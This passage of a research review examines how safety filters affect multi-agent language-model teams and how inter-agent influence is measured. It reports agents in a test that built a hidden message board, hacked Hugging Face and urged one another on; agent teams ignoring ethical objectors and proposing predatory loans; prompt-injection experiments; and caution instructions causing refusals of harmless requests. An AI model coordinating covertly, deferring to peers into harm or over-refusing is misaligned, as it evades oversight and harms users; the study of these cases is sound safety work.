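These results are evidence against the idea that blocking messages generally makes a group more accurate. Suppose five agents discuss the pool's chlorine order. Three want 50 kg because they read the same doctored web page. Two want 10 kg, one based on the label and the other on the manufacturer's manual. A filter that removes unusual opinions blocks the last two messages, so everyone reads only "50 kg". A filter that removes repeats from the same source blocks two of the first three, which leaves one message for 50 kg and two for 10 kg. Both filters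 block two messages, and if the agents follow the majority of what they read, both groups agree completely, but only the second is right. A score that measured only agreement would rate the two groups equally.

Trimming rules resemble the first filter, since they discard extreme values whether or not they are correct. A safety filter that reacts to alarming words may also resemble it. An agent that objects to an overdose has to mention the danger, but one that accepts the dose doesn't, so the filter might block only the objection. The team would then agree more but be less accurate.

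### Working together on something harmful

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson's account of the incident in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws on a talk that OpenAI researchers gave in August. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they set up a hidden message board and used one another's findings. Some also reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so.

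The case for less coordination is much more direct here, because without the board, agents would have had less help and encouragement from each other, and the attack might have failed. But a temporary block would probably not have been enough, because OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary safety filters, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these tests and used models with reduced refusals of cyber requests. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have done more to help agents that were already trying to cheat than to corrupt well-behaved ones. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing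 to defer to their peers.

How much coordination helps an attacker is also uncertain. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which groups of agents found about as many software weaknesses as single agents did for the same amount of generated text. But Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where agents can act at the same time and combine what they find.

Harm can also arise when agents have too little information about one another's work. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Cutting communication between those agents would only have made the larger plan harder for any of them to detect.

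### Organizations that ignore their own objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, compared a single agent with teams of agents in simulated businesses. In each of twelve tasks, profit or another business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that had led to action by US federal agencies, and two involved writing software. On all twelve, the teams scored higher than the single agent on the business goal and lower on ethics.

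One task was to help a bank make more money from consumer loans. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and suggested programs to improve customers' finances instead. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

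The difference remained when the researchers excluded refusals, so it did not arise only because single agents declined to do the work. But it was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The difference was also smaller with models from other companies, though they started from lower ethics scores.

The transcripts suggest that the teams in the study were coordinating badly. Agents worked on narrow parts of a job and lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole job. Some raised concerns by email, and Shen and colleagues observed others ignoring those emails or leaving the objectors out of later conversations. The results could justify giving a sensitive job to one agent instead of a team, but they don't suggest that a team would behave better if its members heard less from one another.

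### Why warnings need links too

People who value coordination reply that agents need to communicate to stop a harmful plan as well as to carry one out. An agent that notices an error or a crime has to reach someone who can act on it, and some tasks can't be done safely without a message from a peer. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents shared many findings with one another, but Anderson knew of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the attack.

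Whether blocking messages at random makes a group safer depends on how many messages the harm and the warning each require. Suppose a filter lets each message through with probability ½. If a harmful plan needs three messages and a warning needs one, the plan gets through 12.5% of the time and the warning 50% of the time, so the filter hinders the plan much more than the warning. If one agent can do the damage alone and a warning must pass through three handoffs, the filter stops 87.5% of warnings and does nothing to prevent the harm. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the first case, while a pool agent about to order a lethal dose is closer to the second.

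Designers can avoid some of this conflict by restricting messages between agents that have no reason to cooperate, while still giving each agent a protected way to reach a monitor or a person. Anderson argues that monitors should run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families, because copies of one model are likely to fail together. Such a monitor would also need to examine the whole workflow, as SafeFlow's final check does.

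## What experiments with language-model teams have found

To show whether a safety measure weakens a team, an experiment has to record both the harm and the useful work that the measure prevents. Few experiments do this well. Some measure harm in teams but helpfulness in single agents, and others use scores that have little to do with finishing a job.

### Instructions and vaccines in a simulated laboratory

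*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents. One managed the project, one controlled the laboratory's robot, and five had other specialist roles. Once the team had started work, the researchers sent one of the five a malicious message meant to bring about a dangerous procedure. Agents that believed the message often passed on a version of it. The researchers counted a run as secure unless an agent ordered the robot to carry out the procedure.

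The team had either no defense or one of four, which the researchers gave to every agent:

- **Passive instruction:** beware of suspicious messages.
- **Active instruction:** also work to stop malicious instructions from spreading.
- **Passive vaccine:** a false first memory in which the agent received a malicious request and refused it.
- **Active vaccine:** a similar memory in which the agent also warned its colleagues.

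The vaccines described unrelated incidents, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. In a separate test, the researchers gave single agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted. These are the averages over five OpenAI models:

| Defense | Secure runs | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
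| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Each security figure comes from 180 runs, 36 per model. With the active vaccine, 162 runs were secure, compared with 138 without a defense. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this improvement is about 6 to 21 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The passive vaccine's improvement could be due to chance, since its interval of about −2 to 15 points includes zero. The active vaccine's security figure was only two or three points higher than those of the two instructions, which is too small a difference to rank it above them.

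The differences in acceptance are much clearer. Both instructions cut it by at least 26 points, with 900 answers each. The vaccines changed it by less than one point, and the same simple calculation makes a true loss of more than about three points unlikely. But the researchers repeated the same 12 malicious messages and six harmless requests many times, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

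The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Secure runs: no defense | Active instruction | Active vaccine | Requests accepted: no defense | Active instruction | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 91.7% | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 100% | 91.7% | 64.4% | 42.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 80.6% | 91.7% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
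| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.6% | 100% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 16.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 77.8% | 90.6% |

The active instruction made the August version of GPT-4o secure in all 36 runs, but that model then accepted only one harmless request in six. GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to become less secure with the instruction, although the gap is only seven runs and could be chance, given the number of comparisons in the table. GPT-4o mini accounts for 13 of the 24 extra secure runs under the active vaccine, but stayed at 50.0% under the passive one. Warnings between agents may therefore have caused much of the improvement, though the active memory could also have made each agent more resistant by itself.

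Neither measure shows whether the laboratory still functioned. A run counted as secure even if the agents had stopped exchanging messages, so a team that could no longer work would have scored as well as one that rejected the attack and carried on. The acceptance test used single replies from agents that received the defense only after an ordinary conversation. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for collaboration and may not track it closely. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it describes the security tax as an observed loss of collaboration efficiency and task performance.

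The experiment mostly supports the view that crude caution causes the loss, because agents turned down harmless requests when given a general instruction to be suspicious, but not when given one concrete example of safe handling. It also gives the first view some support, because "beware of suspicious messages" is the kind of instruction a developer might add after testing an agent alone.

### The same message, delivered or hidden

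A defense changes what agents write early on, which changes everything their colleagues write later. A difference between defended and undefended teams could therefore have many causes. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, avoids this problem by changing only whether one message arrives. The test works as follows:

1. One or more agents discuss a workplace task, such as a payment or a change to somebody's account, and write a recommendation. Zhu saves this work so that it is identical in every comparison.
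2. The last agent receives the recommendation, a neutral text in the same format, or nothing.
3. That agent chooses one of three actions: check the prerequisite and then act, act at once, or do nothing.
4. A program carries out the choice in two versions of the task. In one version the prerequisite, such as an approval, is in place, and in the other it is missing. Fixed rules then decide whether the agent completed the task and whether it broke the policy.

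In 12 of the tasks, the last agent needed a peer to tell it where to look up the prerequisite. In the other 48, it could already choose a safe action without help. Zhu ran every task five times on each of four models, with these results for the teams of four agents on the 48 tasks and for the 12 tasks that depended on a peer:

| Outcome | Real message | Neutral text | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
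| Peer's information needed: safe completion, prerequisite missing | 88.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% |
| Safe action already available: policy violations, prerequisite missing | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Safe action already available: task completed, prerequisite in place | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |

When the agent needed its peer, delivering the message raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points and cut violations from 10.0% to zero. Blocking useful information therefore stopped work and sometimes led the agent to act without the check, as Checker might if it had to approve a dose of chlorine without seeing the label.

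In tasks where the agent could act safely without help, hiding the message cut violations by about 20 points. It also cut the completion of legitimate work by about 40 points, because an agent without a recommendation often did nothing instead of taking the safe option.

This is the most direct test of the causal claim because hiding messages is what a filter does. Hiding information an agent needs is a false block, and hiding a recommendation to break the rules is a correct one. The earlier messages are the same in every condition, so they can't explain the difference. The neutral text also shows that the content of the message matters, not just its arrival.

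Zhu then examined which recommendations caused the violations, using 959 of the saved discussions to compare the original message with neutral text. This follow-up is exploratory because Zhu designed it after seeing earlier results.

| What the message recommended | Cases | Violations with the message | Violations with neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, then act | 713 | 0 | 39 |
| Act at once | 219 | 218 | 21 |
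| Anything else, or unclear | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all the harm came from advice to act at once, while advice to check first prevented violations. On these figures, a filter that replaced only the advice to act at once would have left 21 violations, or 2.2% of cases, and kept the useful advice. The violation rate was 6.3% when every message was replaced and 22.7% when every message was delivered. However, Zhu did not test such a selective filter, and a real one would have to recognize bad advice without knowing the outcome.

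The mix of advice also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting at once in its 240 cases. In teams running on it, real messages raised safe completion by 41.3 points compared with neutral text and left violations unchanged, so blocking the messages would have lowered safe completion without reducing violations. All agents in a team ran on the same model, so the experiment can't separate a model's tendency to give bad advice from its tendency to follow it.

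General caution again reduced useful work. On a smaller set of 192 cases, telling the last agent to treat recommendations as evidence that carries no authority reduced violations by 9.4 points and legitimate completions by 17.7. Telling it to check prerequisites before choosing an action reduced each by 8.9 points. The more specific instruction therefore prevented nearly as many violations, with about half the loss in legitimate completions.

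A single agent with all the information and the same number of model calls completed 93.2% of legitimate tasks and committed violations in only 0.7% of cases. This resembles Shen and colleagues' finding that teams behaved less ethically than single agents. But the single agent also had no colleague giving it bad advice, so the comparison doesn't show that teamwork itself caused the violations.

The size of the benefit where agents needed a peer is less informative than its direction, because Zhu used only 12 such tasks and built them so that the agent couldn't finish safely without the message. No single task produced the gain, which stayed between 72.3 and 76.4 points when any one task was left out. The tasks were synthetic, and the last agent took one action and couldn't ask a question or try again. The experiment therefore supports the first view's claim that false blocks do damage, but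 not the claim that they accumulate until a group can no longer coordinate.

### Taking over unsafe work

Zhu's teams produced their bad advice without an attacker. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested what happens when an agent takes over unsafe work already in progress. They had a modified model write the beginning of the work, placed it in another agent's history and told that agent to continue.

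Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks they inherited in an unsafe state. They did harm 5–45 percentage points more often in the inherited tasks than when someone asked for it directly. An agent that refuses harmful requests from users may therefore fail to stop the same harm when it takes over another agent's half-finished work.

This is a strong reason to screen what agents hand to one another, which supports the second view. But Wu and colleagues did not compare filtered with unfiltered teams or show that one agent's unsafe behavior then spread to others. The inherited work also appeared as the agent's own earlier activity, which may be more persuasive than a message from a peer.

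The researchers also found a different weakness when they checked public testing software. Under the default settings of a widely available coding agent, two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data. A filter on official messages would not have screened this exchange, but cutting the receiving environment's network access stopped it.

### How an agent's history affects its caution

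An agent's history can also make it more cautious. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. Llama-3.3-70B acted safely 23.6% of the time when the harmful request came first and 61.9% of the time after 20 ordinary tasks. All seven models improved, by 9 to 52 percentage points. On separate tests, agents that had actually carried out the earlier tasks kept their ability to do useful work.

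The earlier requests seem to have mattered more for safety than the agents' replies to them. When the researchers replaced the replies with agreeable phrases, random text or nothing at all, safety still improved, but the agents became worse at useful work.

A history full of refusals might also make an agent more likely to refuse harmless requests. In a team, a refusal enters the history of both the agent that asked and the agent that refused, so caution might spread. It might also build up over a session, just as the links in the earlier example became less and less likely to work. But an agent may not react to a colleague's refusal as it does to its own, and may simply find another way to do the job. A spread of caution would support the first view, but the results of Sun and colleagues don't show it happening, since they come from single agents given ordinary tasks.

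### Silencing one member of a group

Fukui reports "collective pathology" in simulations that placed four agents in a closed facility for seven simulated days. On each turn, an agent could speak to everyone, whisper to one colleague or write a private thought. The topics grew more sensitive, and on the last day the group voted on whether to expel a member.

In the first series, a filter blocked one agent's remarks on sexual topics. Under visible censorship, the other agents knew about the filter and saw a marker in place of each blocked remark, while under invisible censorship the remark disappeared without a marker. These conditions resemble a filter that reports a block and one that silently withholds a message.

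Fukui scored the groups on a Collective Pathology Index:

$$\text{CPI} = z(\text{private thoughts}) + z(\text{sexual words}) - z(\text{protective words}).$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. The index was higher under invisible than visible censorship in seven of eight combinations of model and language. Fukui puts the probability of a result this lopsided arising by chance at 3.5%. That calculation treats the eight comparisons as independent, but each censored group contained one agent from each of four models, so the comparisons come from only two sets of conversations, one in Japanese and one in English. The evidence is therefore weaker than a 3.5% probability would normally indicate.

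Comparisons with uncensored groups are even harder to interpret. The index was higher with invisible censorship than without censorship for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Japanese, but it was lower for GPT-4o and Grok-2. The uncensored groups were four copies of one model, while the censored groups mixed four models, so censorship was not the only difference.

The second series used Llama 3.3 70B throughout and varied the safety instructions. Some agents had none, some had a standard safety prompt, and others had that prompt plus six principles and an order to check every output against them. The CPI showed no consistent change. Fukui then built a Dissociation Index:

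$$\text{DI} = z(\text{private thoughts}) + z(\text{protective words}) - z(\text{sexual words}).$$

This index did rise. In English without censorship, it averaged −2.41 with no safety instructions, 0.23 with the standard prompt and 1.35 with the heaviest instructions. But Fukui built the index after seeing that private thoughts and protective words increased under heavier instructions, and says it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

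Neither index measures coordination. Protective words lower the first and raise the second, so the same sentence can improve a group's score on one index and worsen it on the other. Instructions to follow ethical principles will also tend to produce more protective words, whether or not the instructions disturb the group. Fukui acknowledges that counting keywords misses their context and that the results have explanations other than pathology.

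One component, the share of turns used for private thoughts, is more relevant. Each turn allowed only one kind of action, so a private thought replaced a message the agent could have sent a colleague. When run in Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 used 7.2% of its turns for private thoughts in uncensored groups and 25.3% under invisible censorship. That means less communication, although the change in group membership also affects this comparison. The group had no task with a correct result, so there is no way to tell whether the missing messages mattered.

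In the companion study, Fukui used groups of ten and varied how many members had safety instructions, which comes closer to testing what happens as caution spreads through a population. When Fukui extended the test to 16 languages, the pathology index fell as intended in eight and stayed flat or rose in the other eight. In a test of three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. The design is useful, but the outcome is again a count of words and private remarks.

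### Filtering messages to 30 agents

De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a larger network and measured an outcome closer to coordination. Thirty agents repeatedly played a game with their neighbors in which each could gain by exploiting the other, though both did better if they cooperated. Every five rounds, a central coordinator chose a persuasive message from several drafts, some of them manipulative, and sent it to about a fifth of the agents.

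The experiment compared three ways of choosing a draft. The full rules excluded drafts that made false or exaggerated claims, appealed to fear or were very forceful, and then called for weighing the benefits and risks of the remaining drafts. The basic filter made the same exclusions but selected the most forceful remaining draft. The third method excluded nothing.

| Method | Cooperation, main run | Cooperation, five-run average | Ethical score, main run | Ethical score, five-run average |
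|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 30.0% | 27.5% | 0.176 | 0.163 |
| Basic filter | 29.7% | 26.9% | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| No filter | 27.7% | 25.7% | 0.000 | 0.011 |

Cooperation hardly differed, and the small differences could be chance. The Ethical Cooperation Score seems to show a collapse without a filter, but this comes mostly from its formula:

$$\text{ECS} = C \times A \times I \times F.$$

$C$ is the cooperation rate, $A$ measures how little the messages swayed the agents, $F$ measures whether well-connected and poorly connected agents cooperated equally, and $I$ measures the honesty of the coordinator's claims. A misleading message sets $I$ to zero, which makes the whole score zero however well the agents cooperate. When the researchers removed $I$ from the formula, the full rules lost their advantage over no filter, and the difference became −0.012. De Curtò and colleagues defend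 the formula as a moral choice, since they don't want to reward cooperation that depends on deception. That is reasonable for an ethics score, but the collapse in the score is not a failure of coordination.

Cooperation is a better measure for this question, but the experiment limited how much messages could affect it. A formula set each agent's initial chance of cooperating from its personality and experience, and a language model could raise or lower that chance by at most 30 points. The agents' resistance to persuasion usually reduced this shift.

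In another version, the agents followed a simple formula and responded strongly to the messages. They cooperated 72.8% of the time under the full rules and 92.2% without a filter. Filtering did reduce cooperation when agents were easy to manipulate. Consistent with the fourth view, whether this counts as a loss depends on whether the manipulation served a good purpose.

The filter rejected 41.7% of drafts when many were manipulative and 5.0% when few were, yet cooperation was 30.0% in both cases. The extra rejections probably didn't lower cooperation because the coordinator still had an acceptable draft to send. If Checker blocked Planner's only hazard warning, it would have no other warning to use. The filter acted on the coordinator's messages before delivery, so the experiment doesn't test thirty agents that each filter what they receive.

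### Comparing the experiments

The studies differ so much in design that their numbers can't be averaged into one estimate of the cost of safety:

| Study | Agents in a group | Models | What varied | Evidence about useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peigné and colleagues | 7 | Five OpenAI models, the latest from August 2024 | Type of defense | Single agents' replies to harmless requests |
| Zhu | 2 or 4 | Four, including Claude Sonnet 5 | Whether a message arrived, and what it contained | Task completion after one action |
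| Sun and colleagues | 1 | Seven open models, including Gemma 4 | Number of earlier tasks, and what the agent's history contained | Single agents' results on tool-use tasks |
| Fukui, censorship study | 4 | Five, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | Visibility of censorship; amount of safety instruction | None |
| Fukui, companion study | 10 | Three model families, including GPT-4o mini | Share of agents with safety instructions | None |
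| De Curtò and colleagues | 30, with one check at 100 | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B | Rules for choosing a central message | Cooperation in a game |

The age of the models matters most for the security-tax experiment, because later safety training may have changed how models respond to a general warning. Zhu's results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, where instructions to be careful reduced legitimate work by 9 to 18 points. Peigné and colleagues saw acceptance fall by 26 to 35 points, but the two experiments measured different things, so the smaller drop doesn't show that newer models handle such instructions better.

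None of the six studies measured whether a large population of agents still finished a joint task as the filters inside it became gradually stricter. Peigné and colleagues compared kinds of defense but not degrees of strictness. Fukui varied the share of cautious agents in groups of only ten. De Curtò and colleagues varied one threshold, which changed the share of rejected drafts from 26.3% to 79.8%, but they used 2,000 artificial sets of drafts, with no agents receiving the messages. Their check with 100 agents compared only two conditions, the full rules and no filter.

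The experiments from earlier sections don't fill this gap either. The trimming experiments used 15 honest agents and a rule that ignores what a message means, the test of the origin-checking guard had only one agent making decisions, and CoSec tested privacy instructions without gradually varying their strictness. Estimates of the point at which content filters would split a large group of language-model agents, including the 54% threshold for the invented network of 100, therefore still come from calculation rather than experiment.

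## Measuring functional connectivity

Most experiments that test safety measures count refusals, violations or finished tasks, which don't measure how strongly the agents still influence one another. Measuring functional connectivity means assigning a strength to each link between agents, and different methods can give very different strengths for the same link.

### A term from neuroscience

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connection between parts of the brain. *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data* describes structural connectivity as the fiber pathways between regions. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence, meaning that activity in one region helps predict activity in another. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one region on another.

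Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that identifying a functional connection makes no claim about its cause. One region may drive the other, or a third may drive both. They describe research on anesthesia in which a model with a hidden source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, explained recordings from the cortex better than a model of the cortex alone.

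Statistical links also tend to outnumber causal ones. If one region influences a second and the second influences a third, all three become statistically dependent, as *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* explains. In the pool team, Finder's and Checker's figures would move together because both exchange figures with Planner, even though no arrow joins Finder and Checker.

The three kinds carry over to agents as follows:

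| Kind of connectivity | In a team of agents | In the pool team |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | One agent is able to send messages to another | An arrow runs from Planner to Checker |
| Functional, as neuroscientists use the word | The two agents' outputs depend on each other statistically | Checker tends to approve what Planner recommends |
| Effective | One agent's message changes the other's output | Checker would not have approved without Planner's message |

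For agents, functional connectivity has so far meant the extent to which messages change what other agents believe or do, which is closer to what neuroscientists call effective connectivity. The term has no settled meaning, and no standard definition covers safety filtering. *Network Risk Estimation* (2025) uses "functional connectivity graph" for computer networks, where two machines can have a strong link without a direct connection. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for functional networks among the artificial neurons inside one model. Even in neuroscience, concepts and calculations vary widely between studies, according to *Application of EEG in migraine*. A figure for a team's functional connectivity therefore means little without an explanation of how it was measured.

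### Counting messages

The easiest measure is the share of messages delivered:

$$\text{delivery rate} = \frac{\text{messages delivered}}{\text{messages sent}}.$$

Measuring this rate requires only a message log, and it detects a filter that discards incoming messages. But it misses messages that agents withhold, since those never enter the log, and it still counts a message as delivered when a filter has removed its useful content. A low rate may also be harmless, as it was for the search team that did better after a gate cut its messages by 99%.

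A somewhat better measure is the share of delivered messages that the recipient acts on:

$$\text{uptake rate} = \frac{\text{messages followed}}{\text{messages delivered}}.$$

Measuring functional connectivity requires a log of actions and a rule for deciding which actions count as following a message. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) recommends keeping separate records of which messages arrive, which authorizations pass, what agents propose and what their tools carry out. These records would let engineers distinguish a Checker that ignored Planner's advice from one that tried to follow it but lacked permission.

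The main weakness of the uptake rate is that the recipient might have done the same thing anyway. In an invented example, Planner sends Checker 100 recommendations, of which 95 arrive. Checker follows 76 of those, an uptake rate of 80%. Engineers then rerun the 95 cases with a neutral text in place of the recommendation, and Checker still takes the recommended action in 57 of them, or 60%. The recommendations therefore changed Checker's behavior in a net 20% of the 95 cases.

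### Dependence between agents' outputs

When engineers can't rerun an agent, they can still look for statistical dependence in its past outputs. The standard measure is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

$p(x,y)$ is the fraction of rounds in which one agent gives output $x$ and the other gives output $y$, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the fractions in which each output occurs on its own. The result, in bits, measures how much one agent's output reduces uncertainty about the other's. If Planner and Checker each say "order" half the time and "wait" half the time, independently, the mutual information is zero. If they match in 90% of rounds, it is about 0.53 bits, and if they always match, it is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if Checker always says the opposite of Planner, so a high value does not imply agreement.

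Functional connectivity also doesn't imply communication. Suppose two copies of the same model review the same series of orders without exchanging messages. Half the orders mention acid. Each copy flags 90% of those and 10% of the others, and its mistakes are independent of the other's. The two copies give the same verdict 82% of the time, and the mutual information between their verdicts is about 0.32 bits. All of that mutual information comes from their shared training and the orders they both read.

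Agents built on one model can therefore look well connected even after a filter has blocked every message between them. The Gradient Institute, which studies AI risks, lists a related problem, correlated weaknesses in agents built on similar models, among the main ways such systems can fail. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) suggest unusual mutual information between apparently unrelated messages as a sign that agents have formed a covert channel. They also warn that agents with similar designs, prompts or training can converge too early on the same wrong conclusion. Both conditions would make the agents' messages statistically dependent, so mutual information alone can't distinguish covert communication from similar behavior. Bisconti and colleagues have proposed their indicators but not yet tested them.

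Transfer entropy adds the order of events. In its simplest form, which looks back one round, it is

$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y_{t+1};\, X_t \mid Y_t).$$

Transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ measures how much $X$'s latest output improves a forecast of $Y$'s next output, beyond what $Y$'s own latest output already provides. It requires a series of outputs with accurate timestamps. Granger causality, which Friston and colleagues describe, uses the same idea, usually with linear forecasts.

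Transfer entropy can distinguish Planner's influence on Checker from Checker's influence on Planner, which mutual information can't. But a common source can still look like influence. If Finder reads a web page in one round and Checker reads the same page in the next, Finder's output will help predict Checker's even if no message passes between them. Including the page in the forecast would remove this error. Engineers can log what each agent reads far more completely than neuroscientists can record a brain, but they can't log what the agents learned in training.

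Transfer entropy can also miss influence that exists. Once all the pool agents have settled on 25 kg, their outputs no longer change, so there is nothing left to predict. Transfer entropy is then zero, even though any of the agents might still respond at once to a new figure from a neighbor.

An agent can also depend on another agent's messages when they are uninformative. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) therefore measures mutual information between messages and the true state of a simulated environment. This measure is a better test of how much a filter harms the team, but it requires knowing the true state. The simulated groups could do very badly when their members relied too heavily on one another's messages, so stronger influence can leave a group less informed.

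### Redundant and complementary information

Two agents can both be informative because they know the same thing or because each holds part of the answer. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, separates the two cases with a method called partial information decomposition. It divides what two agents' current outputs, $X_i$ and $X_j$, reveal about a later outcome $T$ into four parts:

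$$I(X_i, X_j; T) = U_i + U_j + R + S.$$

$U_i$ is the information that only agent $i$ reveals, and $U_j$ is the information that only agent $j$ reveals. $R$ is redundant information, which either agent reveals alone. $S$ is synergistic, or complementary, information, which appears only when both outputs are known.

Since each agent alone reveals its unique part plus the redundant part, the synergy is

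$$S = I(X_i, X_j; T) - I(X_i; T) - I(X_j; T) + R.$$

Suppose an order comes out right only if Finder and Planner use the same unit of weight, and each picks kilograms or pounds at random. Neither choice alone provides any information about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so $S$ is 1 bit and $R$ is zero. If instead both agents copy one correct yes-or-no answer, either copy is enough to know the answer, and the formula gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$ bits of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy. Blocking one agent's message would destroy all the information in the first case and none of it in the second. Researchers disagree about how to define $R$, which makes mutual information harder to decompose than these examples suggest. Riedl's main definition takes, for each possible outcome, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two agents provide separately.

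Riedl applied the method to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent chose a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They exchanged no messages and didn't see one another's guesses. If they all reacted in the same way, the total tended to swing from one side of the target to the other, so they generally had to adjust by different amounts to succeed.

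Riedl tested 200 groups under each of three instructions. The first gave agents only the rules, the second added an invented personality, and the third also told them to consider what the other agents might do. To check whether apparent synergy was real, Riedl compared it with synergy in shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among agents within a round, which destroyed lasting roles but kept the group's total. Another shifted agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's habits but destroyed the alignment between agents.

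Groups did better when redundancy and synergy were both high, but neither predicted success by itself. Each raised the benefit of the other by about 27% on the scale of the statistical model. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need enough in common to pursue one goal and enough difference to contribute something new. However, the overall success rate did not differ significantly between the three instructions, and the estimated benefit of the third instruction through greater synergy was only marginally significant.

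The evidence for synergy depends partly on the test. One test, which compared pairs of agents with shuffled data, found significant synergy in about 32% of groups. Another, based on the group's total, found it in only 3.5%, fewer than the 5% that chance would normally produce. The combined results of all the groups were still highly significant on that test. Only the groups told to think about others passed a stricter check that also removed the effect of following the feedback. The link with success comes from a single game, so it may not hold for teams that talk.

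Agents who exchanged no messages still produced outputs with measurable joint structure, which is the most useful finding for safety filters. But shared feedback alone did not align them. The agents' guesses, taken three at a time, helped predict the group's next error only in the groups told to think about others.

Small samples also make unrelated agents look dependent. If two agents choose independently among ten equally likely answers, the simplest estimate of mutual information averages about 0.7 bits after 100 rounds, although the true value is zero. After 10,000 rounds, the error is below 0.01 bits. Riedl reduced this error by sorting guesses into two levels and applying statistical corrections, but sorting discards detail. Few teams will exchange enough messages for a reliable estimate that uses the full range of what agents write.

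### Changing one message

The strongest measure compares what an agent does when it receives a message with what it does when the message is altered or missing. If agent $j$ can take action $a$, the influence of a message $m$ from agent $i$ is

$$E_{i \to j} = P(a \mid m \text{ delivered}) - P(a \mid m \text{ replaced}).$$

For Planner and Checker, this is $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$. Engineers need a saved copy of everything else the recipient has read, so that only the message differs between runs, and they need enough reruns to average out the randomness in the recipient's replies. Zhu used this approach to show that hiding a peer's message can either prevent a violation or stop useful work.

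Testing messages one at a time can understate their importance. If two agents send Actor the same hazard warning, removing either copy may change nothing, while removing both could be disastrous. The measured effect also depends on what replaces the message, since neutral text and an empty space can have different effects. A harmful message can also have as much influence as a useful one.

When agents exchange numbers, engineers can vary the message in steps instead of removing it. Yang (2026) does this in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* to measure what the paper calls the coupling gain, $\gamma$. An agent with an opinion between 0 and 100 sees a neighbor's stated opinion and updates its own. Yang repeats this with different neighbor opinions, fits a straight line through the agent's replies, and takes the slope as $\gamma$. An agent with a gain of 0 ignores its neighbor, and one with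 a gain of 1 follows it completely.

Across five models, the gains were as follows:

| Model | Coupling gain | Shift when the neighbor moves from 20 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 9 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 11 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 15 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 17 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 26 points |

Twenty repetitions per model gave narrow margins of error, and rewording the prompt made little difference. But an impersonal number moved the agents about as much as a neighbor's opinion did. In this comparison, DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 for a neighbor's opinion and 0.50 for an impersonal number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. The gain therefore measures how strongly a model responds to a number it is shown, regardless of the source.

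### Influence or a shared starting point

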